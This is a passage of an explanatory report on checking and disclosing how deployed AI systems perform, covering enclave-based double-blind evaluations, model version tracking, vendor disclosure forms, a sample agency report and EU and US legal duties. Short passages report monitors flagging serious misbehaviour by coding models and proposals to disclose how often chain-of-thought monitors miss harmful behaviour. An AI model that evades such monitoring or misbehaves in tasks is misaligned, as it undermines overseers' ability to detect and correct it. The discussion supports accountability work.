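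In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a test of this kind on a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It was meant to protect both sides' secrets. Google did not want to hand over the model's weights, and the evaluators did not want Google to see their questions, which could end up in later training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

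1. One side starts the enclave, and both sides check the signed hash of its software.
2. Google uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code for the test.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. A side may black out secret parts if software confirms that they use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed on.

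OpenMined, the nonprofit that built PySyft, describes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* a test in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions or the answers. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unreleased questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions.

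Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%. This figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors (GPUs), not from a measurement in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck.

The pilot also fell short of its own design. Google could not rewrite all of the model's code in open-source components without a major engineering effort, so the evaluators could not inspect everything, and AVERI accepted this. An enclave should protect its users from the cloud operator unless the operator colludes with the chip maker. But Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires. The model was also small enough to run on a single GPU. Larger models need several, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on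 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that encrypts the links between them.

An attested test shows which model was tested, but not which model decided the bank's 8,000 applications. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that identifies both. Every answer comes with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the model's audit result. If the bank kept these statements, an auditor could confirm which version decided each case. The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors, because its enclaves could not use GPUs. Processing 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a GPU without an enclave. Newer hardware has removed most of that extra cost, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of under 7% for a model of similar size on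 a secure GPU.

Enclaves can have flaws. Before WhatsApp launched AI features that run in enclaves, the security firm Trail of Bits examined the system and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some settings after the chip had calculated the hash. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to run malicious code while the attestation still looked valid. Meta fixed this flaw. Enclaves also protect less well against someone who can tamper with the machine itself, so a company that runs the test on its own computers provides weaker evidence.

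A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of secure chips. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a developer could prove that a particular set of weights produces a claimed score without revealing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues say an earlier method of this type is orders of magnitude slower than their own.

### Outside data, inspectors and whistleblowers

Data that the bank does not control can reveal mistakes that its definitions exclude. A credit bureau may have records showing whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Suppose 400 of 1,000 refused applicants obtained similar loans from other lenders, and 390 of them repaid. The bank may have followed its policy in every case and still turned away many people who would have repaid. These results do not give an error rate for all refusals, because the other lenders probably chose the safest applicants. This check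 requires matching the bank's list of refused applicants with the bureau's records, which usually requires a regulator or a confidentiality agreement.

Regulators can test all five conditions if the law lets them demand original records and question staff. The EU's AI Act gives national authorities access to a high-risk system's documentation and data, and in some circumstances to its source code. The July 2026 amendments expanded the enforcement role of the European Commission's AI Office, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But inspection findings, like audit findings, can go out of date. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system may be different a week later.

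Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate deception. An employee might know that the bank sends difficult applications to a second system with no log, or that managers told reviewers to find fewer errors. An auditor with only the official records could miss both. Employees may see only part of what happened, so their reports still need checking. They also need legal protection from dismissal, and that protection depends on where they work. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of advanced AI developers, but it would not help a loan officer who reported a false escalation rate.

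### Checking without publishing secrets

Most of the checks do not require companies to publish loan files or a model's weights and code, although some require an outsider to see them. Companies can reasonably object to disclosing this material, because loan files contain personal data and the weights and code are valuable secrets.

| Check | What an outsider has to see | What the public can receive |
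|---|---|---|
| Daily hash of the log | One short code | The same code |
| Comparing counts | Case numbers, dates and invoices | The size of any gap |
| Re-reviewing a sample | Complete files, including personal data | The sample size, the errors and the interval |
| Test in an enclave | The attestation and the result | Both |
| Regulator's inspection | Whatever the law allows | The regulator's findings |

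The bank can limit how much the auditor sees. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that encrypts each entry separately, so the bank could unlock the 300 sampled cases without unlocking the other 7,700. Outsiders can sometimes analyse data without receiving a copy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a pilot in which outside researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to study private viewing data from Dailymotion, a French video platform. For audits of the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a redacted version.

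The bank cannot safely publish the files used in a re-review, even with names removed. A reviewer needs the applicant's income, employer and debts to judge a refusal, and those details may be enough to identify someone in a small town. Members of the public therefore cannot repeat the review or judge borderline cases, such as whether the bank was right to ignore an applicant's freelance income. A regulator could instead give a second auditor the same access and publish how often the two auditors disagreed.

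## How to design a report

Outsiders can check a figure only if they know what it measures. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a company that sells AI to US local governments, which claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" on a form that vendors fill in for public buyers. A reader can't tell from this claim how many questions the company asked, whether it wrote them itself or took them from residents, or when it ran the test, so even an auditor with full access to the company's records would not know which test to look for.

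### Choices that decide what a figure means

The examples in this table concern an agency that uses AI to decide applications for benefits.

| Choice | What the report should state | How a figure misleads without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | Whether it counts answers, applications or people | Someone who applies three times looks like three people |
| Denominator | What the percentage is a share of | Staff changed 3% of all decisions but 15% of those they read |
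| Population | Which cases are in and which are out | The figures omit paper forms, which the system reads badly |
| Period | The dates, and a cut-off for late results | The quarter ends before most people have appealed |
| Model version | The version, settings and instructions in use | The figures describe a system that the agency has replaced |
| Definitions | What counts as an error or an escalation | "Error" covers overpayments but not wrongful refusals |
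| Uncertainty | Whether the figure is a full count or an estimate | One error in 100 cases looks as solid as 100 in 10,000 |
| Subgroups | Results for groups likely to fare worse | A low average hides a high rate among the self-employed |
| What is withheld | What is missing, why, and who has seen it | Readers assume that nothing is missing |

A report should give error rates per answer, per conversation, or per whatever unit best matches the harm. Suppose a benefits chatbot gets 1% of its answers wrong and a typical conversation contains 20 answers. If the errors are independent, about 18% of conversations contain at least one. An applicant who acts on the whole conversation needs to know the 18% figure.

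A ratio without a baseline count has a similar weakness. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader can't tell from "half as many" alone whether the flags fell from 2,000 to 1,000 or from 20 to 10.

Comparisons over time need the same population and definitions at both dates. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The team changed many of the questions, added companies such as Alibaba and xAI, and gathered the information itself for six companies instead of relying on their own reports. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs,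 for example, disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Naming the model version

The model version is the hardest item to get right, because the organisation that writes the report may not know it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine developers publish about models that other companies' software can call. All nine give their models dated or numbered names. Only Anthropic's safety evaluation names the exact version that customers can call, though some of its results come from several internal versions. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model running today is the one the developer tested.

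OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" but does not connect that name to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which customers can request. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a series of different models over 19 months. A developer can also change a system's instructions, filters or sources of information without changing the model.

One researcher assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each one. They used only public documents and ordinary customer access, so their results show what outsiders can confirm, not how often developers make secret changes. Better identification is possible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a hash of its contents.

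A benefits agency can work around part of the problem by recording the most specific version name available and the date of every change it learns of, and by rerunning a fixed set of test applications each month to detect unannounced changes. The agency should secure the right to run these tests in its contract, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that forbid outside benchmarking or could be read that way.

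### From model cards to risk reports

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short summary of a trained model's intended use, test results and limitations. IBM's FactSheets appeared the same year, and data cards, which describe datasets, followed in 2022. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) credits these formats and the later system cards with establishing that an AI system should come with structured documentation.

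Many model cards omit the most useful parts. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of many model cards that found the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no meaningful association between the popularity of downloadable models and the depth of their cards.

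| Format | What it describes | Question about deployment that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model and its test results | How well does the model do on this agency's cases? |
| Data card | Where a dataset came from and whom it covers | Do this agency's applicants resemble the people in the data? |
| System card | A model with its safeguards, mostly before release | What has happened since release, and is this still the same system? |
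| Risk report | A developer's argument about severe risks from its models | How often do ordinary decisions go wrong, and for whom? |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its contents as "pre-deployment evaluations". Such a card can help an agency choose a model, but it can't help the agency report how the model performs in use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) adds that documentation often stays the same when the model changes, which leaves hospitals, schools and public agencies unaware of differences between versions.

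A deployer could also copy features of two other cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 opens with a dated list of corrections, one of which fixed a wrong model name on several charts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions explains that Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards. A hospital that uses the model should therefore name the configuration as well as the version.

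System cards have begun to cover some of what happens after a model's release. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra states that OpenAI monitors all use in which outside customers let the model operate tools. To judge the results of this monitoring, a reader would also need the number of alerts and the share that staff confirmed.

In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya list four things to report after release: how people use a model, its effects on society, incidents and breaches of policy, and user feedback. They found that developers collect some of this information but generally do not share it. This is partly due to secrecy, but deployers also hold much of the data and may be unable to share it because of privacy rules or competition. Better system cards would not fill that gap, so the hospital, bank or agency that deploys the model has to write its own report.

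### What vendors told public buyers

Public agencies usually buy their AI systems, and many depend on what the seller tells them. In 2023, a group of US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 member organisations. Its AI FactSheet, adapted from earlier formats such as IBM's, has 23 open questions for vendors on topics including intended use, training data, performance and independent evaluation. Vendors answer in text boxes, and the coalition publishes many of the completed forms.

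Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms independently on a published three-point scale and then settled their disagreements.

Vendors were best at describing intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 forms received the top score. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Vendors were asked for current performance levels, but 21 gave no results, including 18 that mentioned a measure without giving a number. Some vendors answered a different question. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which does not show whether the reports are accurate.

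In interviews, vendors explained why they held back information. Several saw the form as a chance to advertise. They also feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records laws. Others had a reason that is hard to dismiss. They had built their products on another company's model, and that company had not told them what data had gone into it.

The forms were therefore of little use for comparing products or judging their quality. The coalition mostly checks that forms are complete, not that they are accurate, and agencies often rely on general security certificates instead. Buyers did find the forms useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", an agency can ask who the reviewers are and how often they change a result. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms this way and judging quality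 through audits, pilots and tests.

The vendors in the study were probably more open than most, because all of them had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme. The researchers also worked closely with the coalition and found some interviewees through it. They scored what a reader could learn from each form, so a low score does not mean that the product was bad or that the vendor was hiding something.

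Open-ended questions make evasion easy. A vendor can fill a box marked "performance" with praise for its product, but this is harder if the form asks for the number of cases tested, the number of errors, the test date and the product version. Vendors might still leave those boxes empty for legal or commercial reasons, but buyers notice an empty box more easily than a vague paragraph.

### Three proposals for what to disclose

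Three proposals from 2026 would tell companies more precisely what to publish. They concern different subjects, and they leave companies different amounts of freedom.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI: company reports | Governance; strategy; management of impacts, risks and opportunities; metrics and targets | Each company chooses its own metrics |
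| Charnock and colleagues: models that developers use internally | Capabilities; usage; safety measures; governance | Outsiders can hardly verify the answers |
| Davies and Bearman: monitoring of models' reasoning | Outside access; readability; faithfulness; detection; added value | Each developer runs its own tests, so results are not comparable |

*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is a draft from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. It proposes adding information about AI to the financial and sustainability reports that companies already publish. Its main test is materiality, as in an audit, which means a company should disclose only what could affect the decisions of the report's readers.

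The draft suggests metrics such as system performance, incident reports and audit results, but leaves the choice to each company's judgement because AI metrics are still at an early stage. A company could therefore follow every recommendation without publishing an error rate or an escalation rate. If a large vendor's product wrongly refused benefits to 120 people, the vendor's investors might not consider that material. The draft also recognises materiality based on effects on people and society, which could cover those refusals, but the company would decide whether 120 people were enough to count.

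Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, address models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research or producing training data. They give priority to four items:

- the worrying model behaviours that the developer monitors, and its planned responses;
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
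- the safety measures for internal models;
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

Developers would report after any significant change and at least every 90 days. The public would receive a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would receive the sensitive details. This split addresses much of the worry about exposing trade secrets or helping attackers. Charnock and colleagues concede that the reports would be hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. That record deters false statements only if someone eventually learns the truth, which is less likely for a model that outsiders never see. The last of the four items is also weak in the same way as any review rate, since experts could review every change and still catch few of the faults.

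Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, deal with a safeguard for advanced models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of harmful plans. The proposal asks developers to disclose five things:

1. whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design;
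2. how easily a person can read the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4;
3. whether the text reflects how the model actually reached its answer;
4. what share of harmful behaviour the monitor misses;
5. how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

The paper compares disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to October 2026. It rates all three as disclosing the fifth item fully and the other four partly. Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported on each item. Their ratings support a weaker conclusion, since no developer has reported any of the first four items in full.

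They deliberately do not prescribe particular tests, so that developers can adopt better ones and have no fixed target to train towards. However, this means a reader cannot tell whether one developer's monitor is better than another's or only faced an easier test. Developers could make their results easier to compare by also running a shared test, whose maintainers could change the questions regularly. Disclosure may also fail to change what companies do. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, drew criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

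### Who should receive what

An annex to the Partnership on AI draft matches eight kinds of report with six audiences, including investors, regulators, insurers and safety researchers. It has no separate category for people whose applications an AI system has refused, although they need information most urgently.

Tiered disclosure gives each audience the information it can use and limits access to the rest. For a benefits system, the division could look like this:

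| Item | Affected person | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a decision and the data behind it | For their own case | For any case it selects | No |
| Whether a person reviewed the decision | For their own case | For every case | The total |
| How to appeal | Yes, with the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Error and appeal figures | A short summary | Full data | Counts and rates, by group |
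| Confidence level below which the system escalates | No | Yes | No |
| Incidents | Any that affected them | Full reports | A summary without personal details |
| Audit reports | The main findings | The full report | A redacted report |

The case for giving everything only to the regulator is that organisations may be more candid in private. The vendors who worried about public-records laws might have written more if competitors could not read their answers. Charnock and colleagues likewise expect confidential reviews to make developers less wary of scrutiny.

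But if only the regulator sees the audit evidence, applicants lose information that could help them decide whether to appeal, and the regulator cannot easily make up for that loss. Suppose 18% of the system's refusals of applicants with irregular earnings are wrong. A self-employed person who knew this would have a good reason to appeal a refusal, and an advice centre could tell its clients to do so. Without that information, most of those people will probably accept the refusal. Another agency might also buy the same system without learning about the problem.

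Confidential reporting also makes the regulator the only judge. If it fails to act because it is short of staff or reluctant to embarrass another part of government, nobody else can tell. Published figures also give organisations a reason to improve before a regulator forces them to.

Most of the information that applicants and the public need is not sensitive. Knowing that 30 of 500 refusals were wrong does not help a fraudster, but knowing the exact confidence level that triggers a review might. An agency can publish the error rate, give the confidence level to the regulator, and tell the public that the regulator has it.

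### A one-page sample report

The following report is about a fictional state agency that uses AI to decide applications for housing assistance. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

> **Automated decisions on housing assistance, July to September 2026**
>
> This report covers all 10,000 online applications that we closed between 1 July and 30 September. It excludes 1,100 paper applications, which staff decided without the system. We count applications, so someone who applied twice counts twice. Version 3.1 of the system handled every case. We reran the same 200 test applications each month, and the decisions did not change.

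| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| System approved the application | 5,600 of 10,000 | 56% |
| System refused the application | 2,000 of 10,000 | 20% |
| System passed the application to a caseworker | 2,000 of 10,000 | 20% |
| Applicant withdrew before a decision | 400 of 10,000 | 4% |
| Caseworker accepted the system's recommendation on an escalated case | 1,700 of 2,000 | 85% |
| Wrong approvals by the system, in a random sample | 5 of 500 | 1.0% (0.3% to 2.3%) |
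| Wrong refusals by the system, in a random sample | 30 of 500 | 6.0% (4.1% to 8.5%) |
| Wrong refusals: applicants with irregular earnings | 18 of 100 | 18% (11% to 27%) |
| Wrong refusals: all other applicants | 12 of 400 | 3.0% (1.6% to 5.2%) |
| All wrong decisions by the system, estimated | 176 of 7,600 | 2.3% (about 1.5% to 3.5%) |
| Applicant appealed the system's refusal by 31 October | 160 of 2,000 | 8% |
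| Appeal succeeded in full or in part | 40 of 100 decided | 40% |

> We call a decision wrong if two caseworkers, reading the file separately and without knowing the result, both reached a different decision under our written rules. We have corrected the 35 wrong decisions in the sample. We are now re-examining the other 300 refusals of applicants with irregular earnings. We do not publish the confidence level below which the system escalates a case, because applicants could use it to avoid review. The state auditor has it. Nobody outside the agency has checked the figures in this report.

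The estimate of 176 wrong decisions is weighted by the number of decisions each sample represents. It is the sum of 1% of the 5,600 approvals, or 56, and 6% of the 2,000 refusals, or 120. Pooling the samples without weighting would give 35 errors in 1,000, or 3.5%, which is too high because refusals make up half of the pooled sample but only about a quarter of the system's decisions.

The report also shows the system's main weakness, which is wrongly refusing applicants with irregular earnings. They received 400 of the 2,000 refusals, but an estimated 72 of the 120 wrong ones. Appeals had not solved the problem, since only 40 had succeeded by the end of October and another 60 were still pending. The report does not show how well caseworkers decided the escalated cases, because the agency sampled only the system's own decisions. The agency should state this limitation in the next edition or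 sample those cases too.

### Three changes that flatter the same system

The agency could make this system look much better without altering a single decision or inventing a number.

| Change of definition | Original figure | New figure |
|---|---|---|
| A decision is "wrong" only if the agency pays someone who does not qualify | 176 of 7,600, or 2.3% | 56 of 7,600, or 0.7% |
| Staff "agree" with every decision they do not change, including those they never saw | 1,700 of 2,000, or 85% | 9,300 of 9,600, or 97% |
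| An appeal "succeeds" only if the applicant wins in full | 40 of 100, or 40% | 24 of 100, or 24% |

The press release could then state that the system makes incorrect payments in 0.7% of cases, an error rate that leaves out all 120 wrongly refused applicants. It could also state that staff agree with 97% of the system's decisions and that fewer than one appeal in four succeeds.

Two of the new definitions have legitimate uses. A budget office needs to know about incorrect payments, and an appeal that only moves the start of a payment by a week differs from one that overturns a refusal. The second change is harder to defend, because it counts caseworkers as agreeing with 7,600 decisions that none of them read.

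Publishing counts with the percentages would reveal that second change, since readers could see that staff had reviewed only 2,000 cases. It would not reveal the first, because "56 of 7,600" looks complete unless the reader checks the definition and notices that it leaves out wrongful refusals. The agency should print each definition next to its figure. If it changes a definition, it should publish that quarter's result under both the old and new versions.

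## What the law requires to be disclosed

Most laws on high-stakes AI require documents and notices, and only a few require figures. The fictional housing agency in the previous section chose to publish its error and appeal rates. In the European Union, the AI Act would require it to keep logs, assess the system's effects on people's rights and register its use of the system, but not to publish any of the rates in its report.

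### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The table covers the Act's main disclosure duties for high-risk systems. The fines are upper limits for large companies, set at whichever amount is higher.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the information | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs | Developer and deployer | Authorities, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
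| Supply instructions that state accuracy | Developer | Deployer | The same |
| Tell people that the system is used on them | Deployer | Affected person | The same |
| Explain a decision | Deployer | Affected person | Set by each country |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights | Public bodies and some companies | National authority | Set by each country |
| Register the system | Developer | Mostly the public | €15 million or 3% |
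| Monitor the system after launch | Developer | The developer itself | Set by each country |
| Report serious incidents | Developer | National authority | Set by each country |

The last column is based on *Chapter XII*, a copy of the Act's penalty rules kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The list of punishable breaches in those rules omits the articles on explanations, rights assessments, monitoring and developers' incident reports, so each member state sets its own penalties for breaking them. Failing to keep logs can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For a small company the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €150,000. Member states also decide how far public authorities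 can be fined, so any fine for a housing agency would depend on the country.

The rule is stricter for systems supervised by the European Commission's AI Office, which include most systems whose developer also built the general-purpose model inside them. Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can fine these developers up to the €15 million or 3% limit for breaking any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. It must also publish its decisions on breaches, with the company's name and the penalty.

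### When the EU duties begin

Most of these duties do not yet apply because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's research service dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, but its official title dates it to 8 July. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

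| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
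| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules and the main requirements. It does not cover the articles on registration, monitoring, incidents and explanations, which are elsewhere in the Act, so the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation. Someone refused a loan today could argue that this right already exists. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The bank's reading seems more natural, since without a classification there are no systems for the duties to apply to, but the regulation does not settle the point.

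Many systems will remain exempt after the new dates, because a system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using a new loan model in November 2027 and never redesigns it could avoid the high-risk requirements indefinitely, while a competitor that starts in January 2028 would have to meet them all. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

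One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Once the Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. It covers how a developer runs its organisation. The rest, including any that would settle how to measure accuracy, are still in development.

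Standards are voluntary, though, and a company can show compliance in other ways. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli therefore sees the member states as a bigger cause of delay, because the Act cannot work without national enforcement bodies. Euronews (2025) quoted the head of a trade association for testing companies as saying that many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

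### Keeping records

High-risk systems must log events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Developers must do the same with the logs they control, and must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

Six months is short for some of the checks described earlier. An applicant may learn only after a year that others in the same position were refused. By then, a deployer that kept its logs only for the minimum period could no longer show what the system had done. Banks are better able to show this, because they must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

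The Act also leaves open much of what the logs must contain. Its general logging rule requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not list escalations or overrides. A housing agency could comply by recording inputs and outputs and still be unable to calculate how often caseworkers disagreed with the system.

In the United States, Colorado will require developers and deployers of some automated systems to keep compliance records for at least three years. The requirement comes from Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, housing and loans. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026 to replace a broader AI Act from 2024, which it had postponed. The 2024 Act would also have required risk-management programmes and impact assessments,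 but the new law does not. The state's attorney general will enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under Colorado's consumer protection statute.

### Informing the deployer

The EU comes closest to requiring an error figure in the instructions that developers must give deployers. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics. *Article 13* requires the instructions to give the accuracy level that the developer tested and that deployers can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also cover risks to health, safety and rights, the measures for human oversight and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups.

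The developer can choose the metric, and that choice can determine which product looks better. Suppose two companies test loan models on the same 10,000 past applicants, of whom 9,500 repaid.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused | 0 of 9,500 | 400 of 9,500 |
| Defaulting borrowers approved | 500 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |

Model A has the higher accuracy even though it approves everyone and is therefore useless for screening. Banks and applicants would learn more from the two error rates. The Act requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks and methods of measurement. Until these exist, a developer could truthfully declare 95% accuracy for Model A.

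The declared level also comes from testing, so the developer has to follow up after launch. *Article 72*, the monitoring rule as copied on RGPD's data-protection training site, requires developers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Some of this data may come from deployers. Each developer must write a monitoring plan as part of its technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template, only three months before the first high-risk systems must comply. If the template included escalation, override and appeal rates, developers would have a strong reason to collect them in the same form. Authorities could then see the results, but Article 72 gives the public no right to them.

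Some vendors to US local governments said they could not answer questions about a model they had bought from someone else. The Act also addresses this problem, by requiring the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Since the 2026 amendments, breaking this rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The rule exempts free, open-source components unless they are general-purpose models.

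Colorado will require AI developers to describe a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data to the companies that use it, and to explain how to use and review it properly. The law sets no accuracy metric, so a developer can comply without reporting an accuracy figure.

### Informing the affected person

A deployer in the EU will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, a decision about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. This notice need only reveal that the system is in use.

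Someone who is significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system has a right to an explanation. They can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, campaigned for this right and argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. Telling applicants only that their score was below the threshold would not meet that test, because it gives them nothing to dispute.

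EU data protection law already provides a similar right when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025, in a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain how it had actually used the person's data to reach the result, but did not have to hand over the algorithm. The court had earlier held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a bank cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee formally make the final decision.

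Colorado's new law requires a notice when people encounter the system. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the system's part in it. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for a meaningful review by a human. These rights help an applicant whose income was entered wrongly, since the mistake will be visible in the data.

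These explanations help less when the data are right but the system draws the wrong conclusion from them. Neither the EU nor Colorado requires the explanation to include an error rate for people like the applicant, such as the housing agency's rate for people with irregular incomes. An applicant cannot work out that rate from a single decision.

### Registering and assessing

The EU is setting up a public database of high-risk systems. Developers of systems for uses listed in the Act must register before launch, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49* sets out. Each entry gives the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and any certificate from an outside assessor.

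The most informative part of the entry may be the instructions for use, which developers must upload in electronic form. The instructions must declare the system's accuracy, and the European Commission's *Article 71* makes most of the database public and machine-readable. Rejected applicants, journalists and competitors should therefore be able to look up the declared accuracy of most credit and recruitment systems. The figure will come from the developer's own test and have the weaknesses of a metric the developer chose, but they could at least ask why two similar products use different metrics.

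The database has gaps. Developers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control do not upload instructions, and only certain authorities can see the entries. Developers register safety systems for infrastructure such as water and electricity with national authorities instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on a pilot version of the database. Medical devices and other systems that are high-risk only because of product-safety law do not have to appear in the database.

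Deployers register their own use of a system only if they are public authorities or act for one. A public housing agency will have an entry that links to the developer's entry for the system. A bank will have no entry, so an applicant could read the developer's entry without finding out which banks use the system.

The same division affects the rights assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires one before first use from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, what human oversight they have arranged, and what they will do if something goes wrong. All of them must send the results to the national authority, and public authorities must also publish a summary in the database. A bank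 that uses AI for credit scoring must do the same assessment but does not have to publish any of it. Most private employers that use AI to screen job applicants do not have to do an assessment.

An assessment written before a system is first used can only predict harm. Deployers must update it when they consider that something in it has changed, but an agency that never checks a sample of its refusals may not notice that the prediction was wrong.

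### Reporting incidents

Incident-reporting laws cover harm that has already happened, so the disclosures they require are closer to outcome measures. The table compares the EU's rule for high-risk systems with the rules that the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
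| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authority or AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours |

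Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a developer can file an incomplete report and add to it later. The developer must investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A note by the law firm Latham & Watkins on the Commission's draft guidance explains that authorities then have seven days to take suitable measures, which can include recalling the product.

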